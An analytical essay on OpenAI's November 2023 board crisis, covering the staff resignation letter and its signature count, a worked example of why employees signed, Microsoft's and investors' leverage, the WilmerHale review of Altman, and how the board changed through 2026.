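When OpenAI employees wrote to the board on November 20, 2023, they knew much less about why it had fired Altman than the public knows today. Most of their letter was about the directors' conduct. They argued that the way the board fired Altman had damaged the company and showed that the directors weren't competent to oversee it. They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations, but they did not claim that Altman had been honest with the board.

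The signers also gave the executives' version of the weekend. In InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they wrote that the leadership team had advised the directors to resign and had worked "around the clock" for a deal, but that the board had then replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the end of the letter, which contains the threat. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, which had promised jobs to everyone. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. The word "may" left each signer free to stay, so people with no firm plan to quit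 could sign. Because staff had no legal right to choose directors, they had to ask the board to appoint its own successors before it left.

### How the count rose

The letter mentioned Microsoft's new subsidiary, which Nadella had announced late Sunday night. The threat was public by 6:49 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, according to a time stamp in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, so most of the early signers probably signed overnight.

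Tech Monitor reported 505 signatures from a staff of 700, or 72%. Most other outlets put the staff at about 770, which lowers the share to 66%. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) described a copy with nearly 600 names. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 signatures by Monday afternoon.

Sources differ slightly on how many employees signed in the end. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave at least 725. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprinted Financial Times article, gave 747 of 770 by the end of Monday. Others reported 737, 738 or 745, and Field reported more than 750 in 2026. The last list to leak had 702 names, so outsiders can't check the higher numbers. About 745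 of 770, or 97%, is a reasonable estimate, and the board's position would be the same under any of the other figures.

### What leaving would have cost

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a capped share of the company's future profits. The company had no profits to share yet, and holders couldn't sell their units without its consent. In practice, employees could turn units into money only through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranged with outside investors.

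A sale of employees' units in OpenAI was under way when the board dismissed Altman. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation early that year. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to end at the beginning of December, that the money had not yet arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

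Business Insider, as summarized by Best of AI, reported typical base salaries starting at $300,000 and equity packages worth $2 million over four years. According to the same summary, Microsoft promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and some of them doubted that it would.

Employees who left also risked losing all their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, revealed this in 2024. Many of the people who signed the staff letter may not have known it in 2023.

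Business Insider's sources called the threat to move to Microsoft largely a bluff and said most employees did not want to work there, Wccftech reports. But employees had other options. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was also courting OpenAI's researchers and offered to match their salaries, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). An investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. On Monday morning, according to Field, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. She evidently took the risk of departures seriously, even if she wasn't sure that everyone would go to Microsoft.

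### An illustrative example: when does it pay to sign?

An employee deciding alone whether to leave would have weighed a new job against valuable units in a healthy company. Those units would be worth little if most colleagues left, so each person had less to lose by leaving as more people threatened to go.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee holds units worth $1 million at the tender price and considers only self-interest. Let *s* be the share of colleagues who sign, and assume the following:

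- The chance that Altman returns is equal to *s*. One more signature doesn't noticeably change it.
- If he returns, everyone keeps the full $1 million, but people who didn't sign suffer damaged relationships and prospects, which the employee counts as a loss of $100,000.
- If he doesn't return, the signers go to Microsoft. They give up their units and get a package that the employee values at $400,000 because the promise is only verbal. Those who stay keep their units, which lose value in proportion to the number of people who leave.

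The gain from signing is then $100,000 × *s* − (1 − *s*) × [$1,000,000 × (1 − *s*) − $400,000].

| Colleagues who sign | Value of units if Altman stays out and the employee remains | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | −$440,000 |
| 30% | $700,000 | −$180,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $0 |
| 70% | $300,000 | +$100,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | +$120,000 |

The employee should sign only if more than 50% of the staff do, even though their opinion of Altman is the same either way. A letter like this will therefore tend to be signed by either very few employees or nearly all of them. The first published count was 505 names, or 66% of the staff, so anyone in this position who saw it had a reason to join.

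The example also shows roughly how much Microsoft's offer mattered. If the package is worth nothing, the tipping point rises from 50% to about 73%, and 505 signatures are no longer enough. If instead there is no penalty for refusing to sign, it rises only to 60%. Different assumptions would give different thresholds, but a good outside option always lowers the number of signatures needed to persuade the next person.

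Someone has to sign a staff letter first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in 1978 that people differ in how many others must act before they will, and that a few people with low thresholds can set off everyone else. He also warned against inferring what a crowd wants from what it does, because two groups with nearly identical preferences can behave in opposite ways. At OpenAI the executives signed first, with Murati's name at the top, and other employees then had to decide whether to refuse a letter their own bosses had signed.

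### What the board would have had left

If every signer had left, the directors would have kept about 25 employees, Shear, and the company's code, models and contracts. They would still have had legal control of OpenAI but almost nobody to run ChatGPT or train its successor. Customers were already looking for alternatives, and the Irish Times reported that more of them were contacting rivals, including Anthropic, on Monday.

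The same article cites a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations who said the board was prepared to test whether employees would quit. This had some logic, because if the Microsoft plan was a bluff, some staff would have stayed and others would have scattered among several companies, so Altman would not have kept his team together. But even a partial walkout could have ruined OpenAI, and the nonprofit's influence over AI depended on controlling a leading developer. The directors would have risked both the company and that influence on a guess about how several hundred employees they hardly knew would act.

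### Why people signed

Many of the signers probably felt real loyalty to Altman, having joined a company that he ran and that was doing extremely well. Later departures are consistent with this. By late September 2024, at least 24 of the first 505 signers (about 5%) had left OpenAI, compared with at least 19 of the roughly 68 employees missing from the last leaked list (about 28%). However, many of those missing worked on long-term safety and had other reasons to leave.

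Employees who signed the letter were not necessarily loyal to Altman. Todor Markov, a researcher among the first 505 signatories, later joined Anthropic and told a court that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit agreements, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov may have changed his mind after the agreements came out, or may never have signed for Altman's sake. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily support the board, either. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, was not on the leaked lists of signatories, but he publicly called for the directors to resign.

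The financial motive is the easiest to document, since nearly everyone held units. The sale went ahead after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, according to a New York Times headline that the pseudonymous writer Gwern lists. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. But a collapse would have destroyed the employees' work as well as their money, so one can't tell from a signature which of the two a person was trying to save. Staff who had joined recently also signed, though they had few vested units to sell.

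Anger at the board fits the letter's text best. Someone concerned only about money could have asked for Altman's return without asking the directors to leave, but the signers demanded that all of them resign. Altman's side also encouraged this anger. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about "an evil coup". This evidence is secondhand, but the board had given staff no detailed account of its own to counter such a story.

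Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign. Pressure probably mattered most for the last 240 or so signers, who could see that a majority had already signed and that Altman might soon be their boss again. It is a weaker explanation for the first few hundred, who signed when the outcome was much less certain. The order of names is only a rough guide to when people decided to sign, because the shared document reportedly crashed and some people had to wait to be added.

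Employees seem to have signed more out of fear that the company would collapse, and anger at the directors who had put it at risk, than out of devotion to Altman. Most had no way to judge whether he had misled the board, but they could all see what was happening to OpenAI.

### Sutskever and Murati

Two of the signers knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone. Sutskever had written the 52-page memo, and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. Both still signed a letter complaining that the board had provided no written evidence. The complaint was literally true if the directors had shown the memo to nobody else, but it must have seemed strange to the three directors who had read it.

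Sutskever and Murati could both sign the letter without changing their opinion of Altman if they preferred an orderly change of leadership to his return, and his return to the destruction of OpenAI. On Thursday, when the board acted, an orderly change still seemed possible to Sutskever. By Monday it no longer was, so someone with those preferences would support Altman's return. This fits their testimony, in which both stood by their criticisms of Altman but said they had feared for the company.

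That account may be too kind to both of them. Murati was in a position to make an orderly change work, and Toner thought she had let it fail. Sutskever was under heavy pressure from staff over the weekend, The Irish Times reported, and had billions of dollars in OpenAI shares. He signed a demand that every director resign but didn't say that he would resign himself. In his public apology, he expressed regret for taking part in the board's actions, Fortune (2023) reported, but he didn't say that the board's accusations were false.

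The board could hardly use any of this without exposing Murati as its source, and she could have denied wanting a dismissal.

### Why most employees couldn't do this

Employees usually have little say over who leads a company, because they are replaceable and can't all leave at once. OpenAI's researchers were hard to replace in 2023, when few people had experience training the most capable models. But to continue their work elsewhere, they also needed enormous amounts of computing power, which few employers could provide. Salesforce could match their salaries but had no comparable laboratory. Microsoft already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and it was willing to take everyone, so the staff could threaten to leave as a group.

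The staff mainly had the power to block. They could make the board's choice of chief executive unworkable, but they couldn't dictate the settlement, which left D'Angelo on the board and Altman and Brockman off it. Their power also depended on nearly all of them wanting the same thing at the same time. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) describes how that unity was gone by May 2024. An employee who resigned alone that spring had no such leverage and could lose millions of dollars in vested equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement, until OpenAI gave up the practice after Piper's reporting.

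## How Microsoft and other investors had leverage without board seats

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and no vote on who ran the company, but its offer of jobs gave almost all the staff somewhere to go. OpenAI's other big investors had no seats either, and achieved much less. Unlike them, Microsoft supplied things that OpenAI couldn't work without, and it could use OpenAI's technology on its own.

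Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. The resulting *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most thorough account of the relationship. It draws on internal documents from both companies, though the published version leaves out many commercial details.

### What Microsoft held

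Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in three rounds: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The day after Altman's dismissal, Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported that OpenAI had not yet received most of the latest round. A significant part of the $10 billion was cloud computing, which Microsoft would provide in stages. So Microsoft, unlike investors who have already paid, still had funding it could try to delay. The relevant contract terms aren't public, and they may not have allowed Microsoft to do so over a change of chief executive.

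Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. OpenAI had to run its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and buy the supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Even if the contract had allowed it, the directors couldn't have found a new supplier over a weekend, as they could a new chief executive. The CMA concluded that this dependence allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

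Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology. The license excluded artificial general intelligence but covered the existing models, so Microsoft could keep running them on its own servers if the two companies fell out. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that "we are below them, above them and around them". According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he testified in 2026 that his remark referred to the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in it even if OpenAI had imploded.

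Microsoft's contracts gave it approval rights over "major decisions" at OpenAI, such as mergers, payouts and changes to the company's structure, but the nonprofit still chose the chief executive. In 2019, these major decisions required the consent of limited partners who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft alone had put in 85% of it, GeekWire reported.

The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, that Microsoft never did, and that the 2023 agreements dropped the right. A Microsoft director still in office in November 2023 couldn't have outvoted the four who dismissed Altman, since four would still have been a majority of a seven-member board. But if the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four would have had to remove Microsoft's director too, get that director's signature, or call a meeting with 48 hours' notice.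 Any of these would have made it harder to surprise Microsoft.

Microsoft also needed OpenAI. It had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had therefore taken on a "massive dependency", GeekWire reported. In January 2023, a memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment.

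Microsoft's license protected the products it already sold, but better models would have to come from OpenAI's researchers, who might soon leave for different companies. Threatening to cut off OpenAI's money or computing power was unattractive because doing so would have hurt Microsoft's own business. Hiring the researchers would protect that business and also put pressure on the board.

### From the Friday call to the new board

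Microsoft had the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), but it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before he did. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati had sounded as if a truck had run her over. Nadella testified that a director should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) records two changes in Microsoft's public position in five days. On Friday, Nadella promised continued support for "Mira and the team" and did not mention Altman. Late on Sunday, he said he looked forward to working with Shear and announced in the same statement that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Tuesday night, he welcomed the changes to OpenAI's board.

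In private, Microsoft worked with Thrive Capital and Tiger Global over the weekend to bring Altman back, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (reprinted in Gulf News as *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*). McCauley recalled a discussion in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella testified that he never demanded this. Both accounts can be right, since Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's computing power and didn't need to make a demand for the directors to take its wishes seriously.

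The CMA found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Microsoft therefore heard mostly from people who wanted Altman back, although news reports described Nadella as a mediator, who would normally talk to both sides. Nadella said at the trial that he suspected "jealousies" were behind the dismissal.

By Monday, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was publicly calling for new governance at OpenAI and saying that "surprises are bad", according to Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*, said it would accept Altman's return if the directors resigned and the governance changed. Less than a day earlier, Microsoft had welcomed the new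 chief executive those directors had appointed.

On Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their opinions of possible directors. An unredacted copy of the messages, described by GeekWire, shows that Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong strong no". Scott suggested the investor Bing Gordon, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

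This was a commercial standard for choosing a charity's directors, a point Musk's lawyers emphasized. When asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He added that Altman had started the conversation and that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. The board did ignore much of Microsoft's advice. None of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft suggested joined at first, according to The American Bazaar, and Summers joined even though Brad Smith had called him too risky. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, became a director in March 2024.

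### Whether the job offer was real

Microsoft began preparing to hire OpenAI's staff before it said so publicly. On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Smith about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), which Microsoft would fund to support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Smith wrote that the papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday, although Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) states that the subsidiary already existed on Saturday morning.

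Microsoft had also calculated what hiring OpenAI's team would cost. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the figure was about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity, GeekWire reported. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Even the lower estimate is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. It averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though the most senior would presumably have received far more. The employees who worried that Microsoft's promise was only verbal probably didn't know that the company had calculated the cost.

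Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band". He feared that Altman and Brockman would start a competing company, or that they and their colleagues would join Google or Musk's xAI. He had reason to present the offer as defensive, because Musk was suing Microsoft and accusing it of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. But the messages from 2023 support his account. It also makes financial sense, because if Microsoft expected to earn $92 billion from OpenAI's work, $25 billion was a plausible price for keeping the people who did it.

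He also said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and within hours of announcing Altman's new job, Microsoft was open to his return to OpenAI. The offer therefore looks like a real plan that Microsoft hoped not to use. This made it more effective in the negotiations, because the directors couldn't safely treat it as a bluff. Carrying it out would have been expensive for Microsoft, but the company would have lost more if the researchers had gone to a rival.

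### What the venture investors could do

Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Khosla Ventures also wanted Altman back, but had far less to bargain with. Most of OpenAI's venture investors had bought in that April through a $300 million tender offer that valued the company at $29 billion (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). They had already paid for their stakes, which gave them a share of future profits but no control. They also had a lot to lose, because the sale under way in November would have almost tripled the value of those stakes on paper.

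Thrive was the only one of the four with an obvious payment to withhold, because it was leading that sale and hadn't sent the money. A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Thrive would go ahead if Altman returned. The money was for employees who wanted to sell their units, so withholding it gave the staff a reason to press the board but didn't affect OpenAI's own budget.

The other investors relied on persuasion. Tiger joined a group of investors urging the directors to reverse their decision. Sequoia talked to Altman about his next steps and encouraged Microsoft's executives to help arrange his return, a source told The Information. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of OpenAI's earliest investors, said on Monday that the path would be smooth if D'Angelo changed his mind, as Sutskever had, and that otherwise there would be "a multi-month legal battle".

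Some investors consulted lawyers about suing the board, but their case would have been weak. They held interests in the business, while the directors who dismissed Altman owed their duties to the nonprofit that controlled it. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Tong, Hu and Godoy in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor." OpenAI also ran the business through a limited liability company, which may have protected the directors further, because the law lets such companies limit by contract the duties owed to investors.

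Even shareholders in an ordinary company would have struggled to win a lawsuit against the board, since courts give directors wide latitude to make business decisions that turn out badly. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Tong and colleagues that directors are allowed to "fire visionary founders". OpenAI's investors had also signed documents with a warning that the mission came before their returns. A suit might still have frightened directors with the cost of defending it, but it would have taken months. The staff were threatening to leave within days, and Altman was back before any of the investors sued.

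### Whether Microsoft or the staff decided the outcome

Wang reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called Microsoft "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. The CMA was more cautious, calling Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events. It thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that he, the executives and the staff each made an important contribution. However, the CMA was assessing whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's commercial policy, and a company can change the outcome of a single decision without that much control.

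Part of Microsoft's leverage seems to have come through OpenAI's staff. The directors held out all weekend against Microsoft, the venture investors and OpenAI's own executives, and then hired Shear. They gave way only after nearly every employee had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a threat made hours after Nadella announced his new team there. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors and made the threat of a mass departure much more credible, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

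If Altman and Brockman alone had gone to Microsoft, the board would have kept a working company under Shear, and Microsoft had already said it would work with him. If the staff had threatened to quit but had no offer from Microsoft, they would probably have scattered, and the board might have survived. The board could not withstand the staff's threat, but that threat probably would not have been strong enough without Microsoft's money and computers.

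Microsoft had less influence over who replaced the directors. The staff letter had named Bret Taylor as a suitable director, and he became chairman, while Microsoft's candidates had to wait.

### The observer seat and later contracts

In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An observer can usually attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the right in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary.

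Scrutiny from competition regulators is another likely reason the observer right ended. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry on December 8, 2023, because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return, and later cited the end of the observer right as one sign that Microsoft's influence was limited. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that other important parts of the partnership also changed during the inquiry. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the regulator had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

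Microsoft's larger gains came from its contracts. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure in 2025, and in the deal that followed, Microsoft removed the cap on its returns, extended its rights to OpenAI's technology to 2032 and got OpenAI to commit to buying $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In 2026 the two companies also made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive.

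Microsoft lost relatively little by giving up its observer seat. It already had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and an observer might not have been able to warn it of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, because the directors acted by written consent without holding a meeting.

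## What makes an inquiry independent: the law-firm review and OpenAI's new board

The November 2023 settlement left open whether Altman had done anything wrong, and the new directors promised an independent review. An inquiry into a chief executive is independent if the chief executive didn't choose the people running it and they don't depend on the chief executive. But influence can enter through decisions about who commissions the inquiry, who investigates, what it covers, which witnesses and documents investigators can reach, how to protect people who speak, and what to publish.

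Law firms give boards fairly standard advice on how to begin an investigation. Skadden's *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021), a guide for directors facing allegations against an executive, recommends first assessing how serious the allegations are, setting up a structure to oversee the investigation (often an independent committee) and hiring outside lawyers. King & Spalding advise boards to hand the investigation to their audit committee, particularly if its members are independent directors. Tapestry Networks (2023), summarizing discussions among audit committee chairs, lawyers and forensic accountants, starts with whether the board should lead the investigation at all. That decision was easy at OpenAI because only the board ranked above the chief executive.

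The old board had advisers but did little of this before it dismissed Altman.

### Who oversaw the review

Taylor and Summers made up the committee in charge of the review. D'Angelo, the third member of the interim board, was not on it, presumably because he had voted for the dismissal and was a witness. The committee, not Altman, chose the lawyers. OpenAI said the committee interviewed several leading law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, whom it hired on December 8, 2023.

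Altman did have a say in who picked the law firm. During the settlement talks, he proposed that Taylor handle the inquiry, and he accepted Summers against the advice of Microsoft's president. In his message to staff on returning as chief executive, Altman thanked both men for having "put their lives on hold" to help. He also said he looked forward to working closely with the new directors on their next tasks, which included overseeing the review. The remark was probably just courtesy, but the subject of an inquiry shouldn't be working on it with the people who oversee it.

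In their Economist article, Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first act was to commission the review. According to the journalist Ronan Farrow, the departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving. On this account, both sides accepted the two men, much as parties to a dispute agree on an arbitrator.

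Unlike an arbitrator, whose job ends with the ruling, Taylor and Summers had to keep OpenAI running whatever they decided, and they had just seen what happened when a board dismissed Altman. They were also reviewing the decision to rehire him, part of the same deal that had given them their seats. They were independent in the usual sense, since they didn't work for Altman or depend on him for their income, but they had strong reasons to hope that the lawyers would find nothing that forced them to act.

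### Scope, witnesses and protection

OpenAI reported that WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, as well as other issues they found themselves. This is a substantial amount of work for a three-month review.

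A forum comment titled *An OA update* gave a less flattering description. It relayed hearsay from unnamed sources that the investigation was narrowly about the firing and that the investigators weren't offering witnesses confidentiality. The first claim is partly consistent with OpenAI's description, since the committee had asked for a review of the events around the dismissal, not of Altman's whole career. The second is plausible because lawyers in a company's internal investigation usually warn witnesses that they represent the company, which can decide what to do with what the witnesses say. The lack of confidentiality is a more serious problem when the person under investigation already has his job back and is the witnesses' boss.

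WilmerHale could not compel anyone to talk. OpenAI said "many" employees cooperated, which leaves open how many declined. It announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline on the day the review ended, too late for anyone to use it for the review. OpenAI was also still using the exit agreements that put departing employees' vested equity at risk, so anyone thinking of speaking frankly and then resigning had a reason to be careful.

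Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit later testified under oath and faced questions from hostile lawyers. WilmerHale's interviews could not match that, but they took place within months of the events, when memories were fresher.

### What "did not mandate removal" means

OpenAI published a summary of the findings on March 8, 2024. WilmerHale mainly found that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal. It also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

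Some conduct, such as a large fraud, is so serious that a board's only responsible choice is to dismiss the chief executive. For a wide range of less serious conduct, the board may either dismiss them or keep them. WilmerHale placed Altman's conduct in this range, so the old directors were entitled to dismiss him and the new ones to have him back. The finding leaves open which decision was better and whether anything Altman told the board was false.

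WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means only that the directors gave their real reasons, and they could still have been mistaken about Altman.

The finding that removal wasn't mandated also doesn't mean that the lawyers found no lies. No general rule requires directors to dismiss a chief executive who has lied to them, and they may decide that the company can't do without that person.

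Taylor and Summers described the review's finding about safety more broadly than the published summary does. In The Economist, they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. According to the summary, the directors had not dismissed Altman because of worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The published finding doesn't address Toner's complaint, which was about inaccurate reports on safety procedures rather than a dangerous product.

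Journalists interpreted the result differently on the same evening. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), went too far, but the article's first sentence said more carefully that he was cleared of any wrongdoing that "would have mandated being fired". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, led with the loss of trust instead. Taylor was kinder to the former directors than OpenAI was in its summary. He told reporters the review had concluded that they "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). That phrase is not in the summary.

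### The missing report

OODA Loop also reported that the lawyers had "submitted their report" that day. OpenAI's announcement mentions no such document, only several briefings to the committee and the committee's own summary. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the findings were kept out of writing and that only an 800-word press release ever emerged. He said many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary and many people at OpenAI were shocked. WilmerHale's earlier investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had produced published reports hundreds of pages long.

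The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had misstated their accounts, and shareholders, creditors and regulators were demanding an explanation. Private companies often keep such findings to themselves. Lawyers also have an ordinary reason to report orally, since a written report may end up in the hands of someone suing the client. Musk had first sued OpenAI on February 29, eight days before the review ended, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether the company had misled investors.

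These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to have no report at all. OpenAI could have kept a full report confidential and shown it to each new director. Without one, directors who joined later have had to rely on what Taylor and Summers chose to tell them, and Summers has since left. A charity that claims a duty to humanity also has less excuse for secrecy than an ordinary private company.

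Taylor and Summers defended the review by citing its scale and the people interviewed. They wrote that they had carefully considered ample input from both Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo's endorsement of Altman is a better argument for the review. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November, but he was also one of the three members of the board that, Taylor announced, had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have heard something that changed his mind about Altman's conduct, or he may simply have accepted that OpenAI would not survive a second attempt to remove him. A written report might have shown why he changed his position.

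### From three directors to eleven

On the day it published the findings, OpenAI's three-member board elected three more outsiders and returned Altman to the board seat he had lost. The new outsiders were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The table tracks the nonprofit's board, which has been called the OpenAI Foundation's board since the October 2025 restructuring.

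| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor, Summers (D'Angelo stayed) | McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo | | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | | 10 |
| 2025 | | Simo | 9 |
| November 2025 | | Summers | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | 10 |
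| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | 11 |

Neither departure since March 2024 seems to have followed a dispute with Altman. Simo became OpenAI's head of applications in 2025, so staying on the board would have meant overseeing a company she helped run. Illness later forced her out of that job, and in July 2026 she moved to a part-time advisory role, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). Summers resigned after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025).

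Vélez runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. The OpenAI Foundation said they were appointed for their experience with technology, large institutions and philanthropy. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interpreted their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, which could come as soon as 2027. This interpretation is persuasive because OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing the month before (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026).

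### More expert, and more independent?

The new board soon added directors with experience running large organizations, which the old board had largely lacked. Desmond-Hellmann had led a university campus and one of the world's biggest charities. Seligman had handled the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and Nakasone had run the National Security Agency. Before dismissing Altman, directors like these would probably have asked how the staff and Microsoft would react.

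The board at first lost expertise in AI. Sutskever was one of the field's leading scientists, and Toner studied AI policy. After they left, the board had no AI researcher for more than eight months, until Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024. When Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined the following January, OpenAI listed AI safety among the fields in which its board already had depth, though that depth came mainly from Kolter.

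The board is also more independent of Altman by the usual measure. OpenAI's *Our structure* classes every director except Altman as independent. By that definition, ten of the eleven current directors are independent, compared with three of six in November 2023. If the nonprofit still decides by simple majority, Altman now needs five allies to block his removal, up from two on the old board. But the larger board makes a surprise dismissal harder, because six directors would have to agree and keep it secret.

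Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi don't rely on Altman for a job, but they aren't independent of the AI business. Taylor runs an AI startup, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company Quora sells access to chatbots. Ogunlesi founded an investment firm with large interests in data centers. Because all three do well when the industry grows, they may be slower than Toner was to object to Altman's plans for expansion.

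Most of the charity's directors also sit on the board of the company that the charity is supposed to hold to its mission. Inside Philanthropy reported that this overlap worries watchdog groups, and that Altman's seat on the charity's board has drawn some of the sharpest questions.

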